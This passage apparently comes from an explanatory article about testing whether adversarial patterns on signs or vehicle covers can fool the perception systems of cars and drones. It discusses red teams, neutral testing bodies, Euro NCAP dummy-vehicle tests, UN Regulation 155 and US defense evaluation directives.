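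A failed attack is stronger evidence of safety when the attackers had every advantage. If a skilled team had a product's parameters, designed its patterns for the whole system and still could not change what the machine did, an outsider with a surrogate model would probably do no better. Repeated failures of this kind across several makes of car or drone should persuade most people that those products are reasonably safe from this type of attack, at least until the software or the attacks change.

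### Who could run the tests

Makers are best placed to give attackers those advantages because they have the parameters, know how long a car needs to store a sign, and can see why an attack failed. But they have an interest in finding that an attack fails, and its inventors have the opposite interest. A neutral body could therefore set the test protocol, with the maker supplying the product and the inventors supplying the pattern. The inventors could share the print file privately, which would allow an exact repeat without making the pattern public.

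Some of the facilities already exist. SwRI has built a framework for repeatedly testing its patterns against various detection programs, which covers the early steps but not tests on a moving vehicle. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, tests automatic braking by driving cars towards soft, full-size dummy vehicles. Testers could put an adversarial cover on one dummy and a bold but non-adversarial cover on another. Approval authorities could add a patterned sign to the physical tests that UN Regulation 155 requires.

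The US Department of Defense has a testing office whose duties for weapons are close to the fifth step. A January 2023 directive, quoted by the National Academies committee, has this office evaluate the autonomous weapons it oversees in "realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". The committee wants the testers to work closely with red teams, specialists who play the attacker, so that tests include the weaknesses the red teams find. It also wants them to test the whole system, not only the AI component, because how the component is integrated can make an attack easier or harder. Much of this work may remain secret, so it could inform the armed forces but not settle the public debate.
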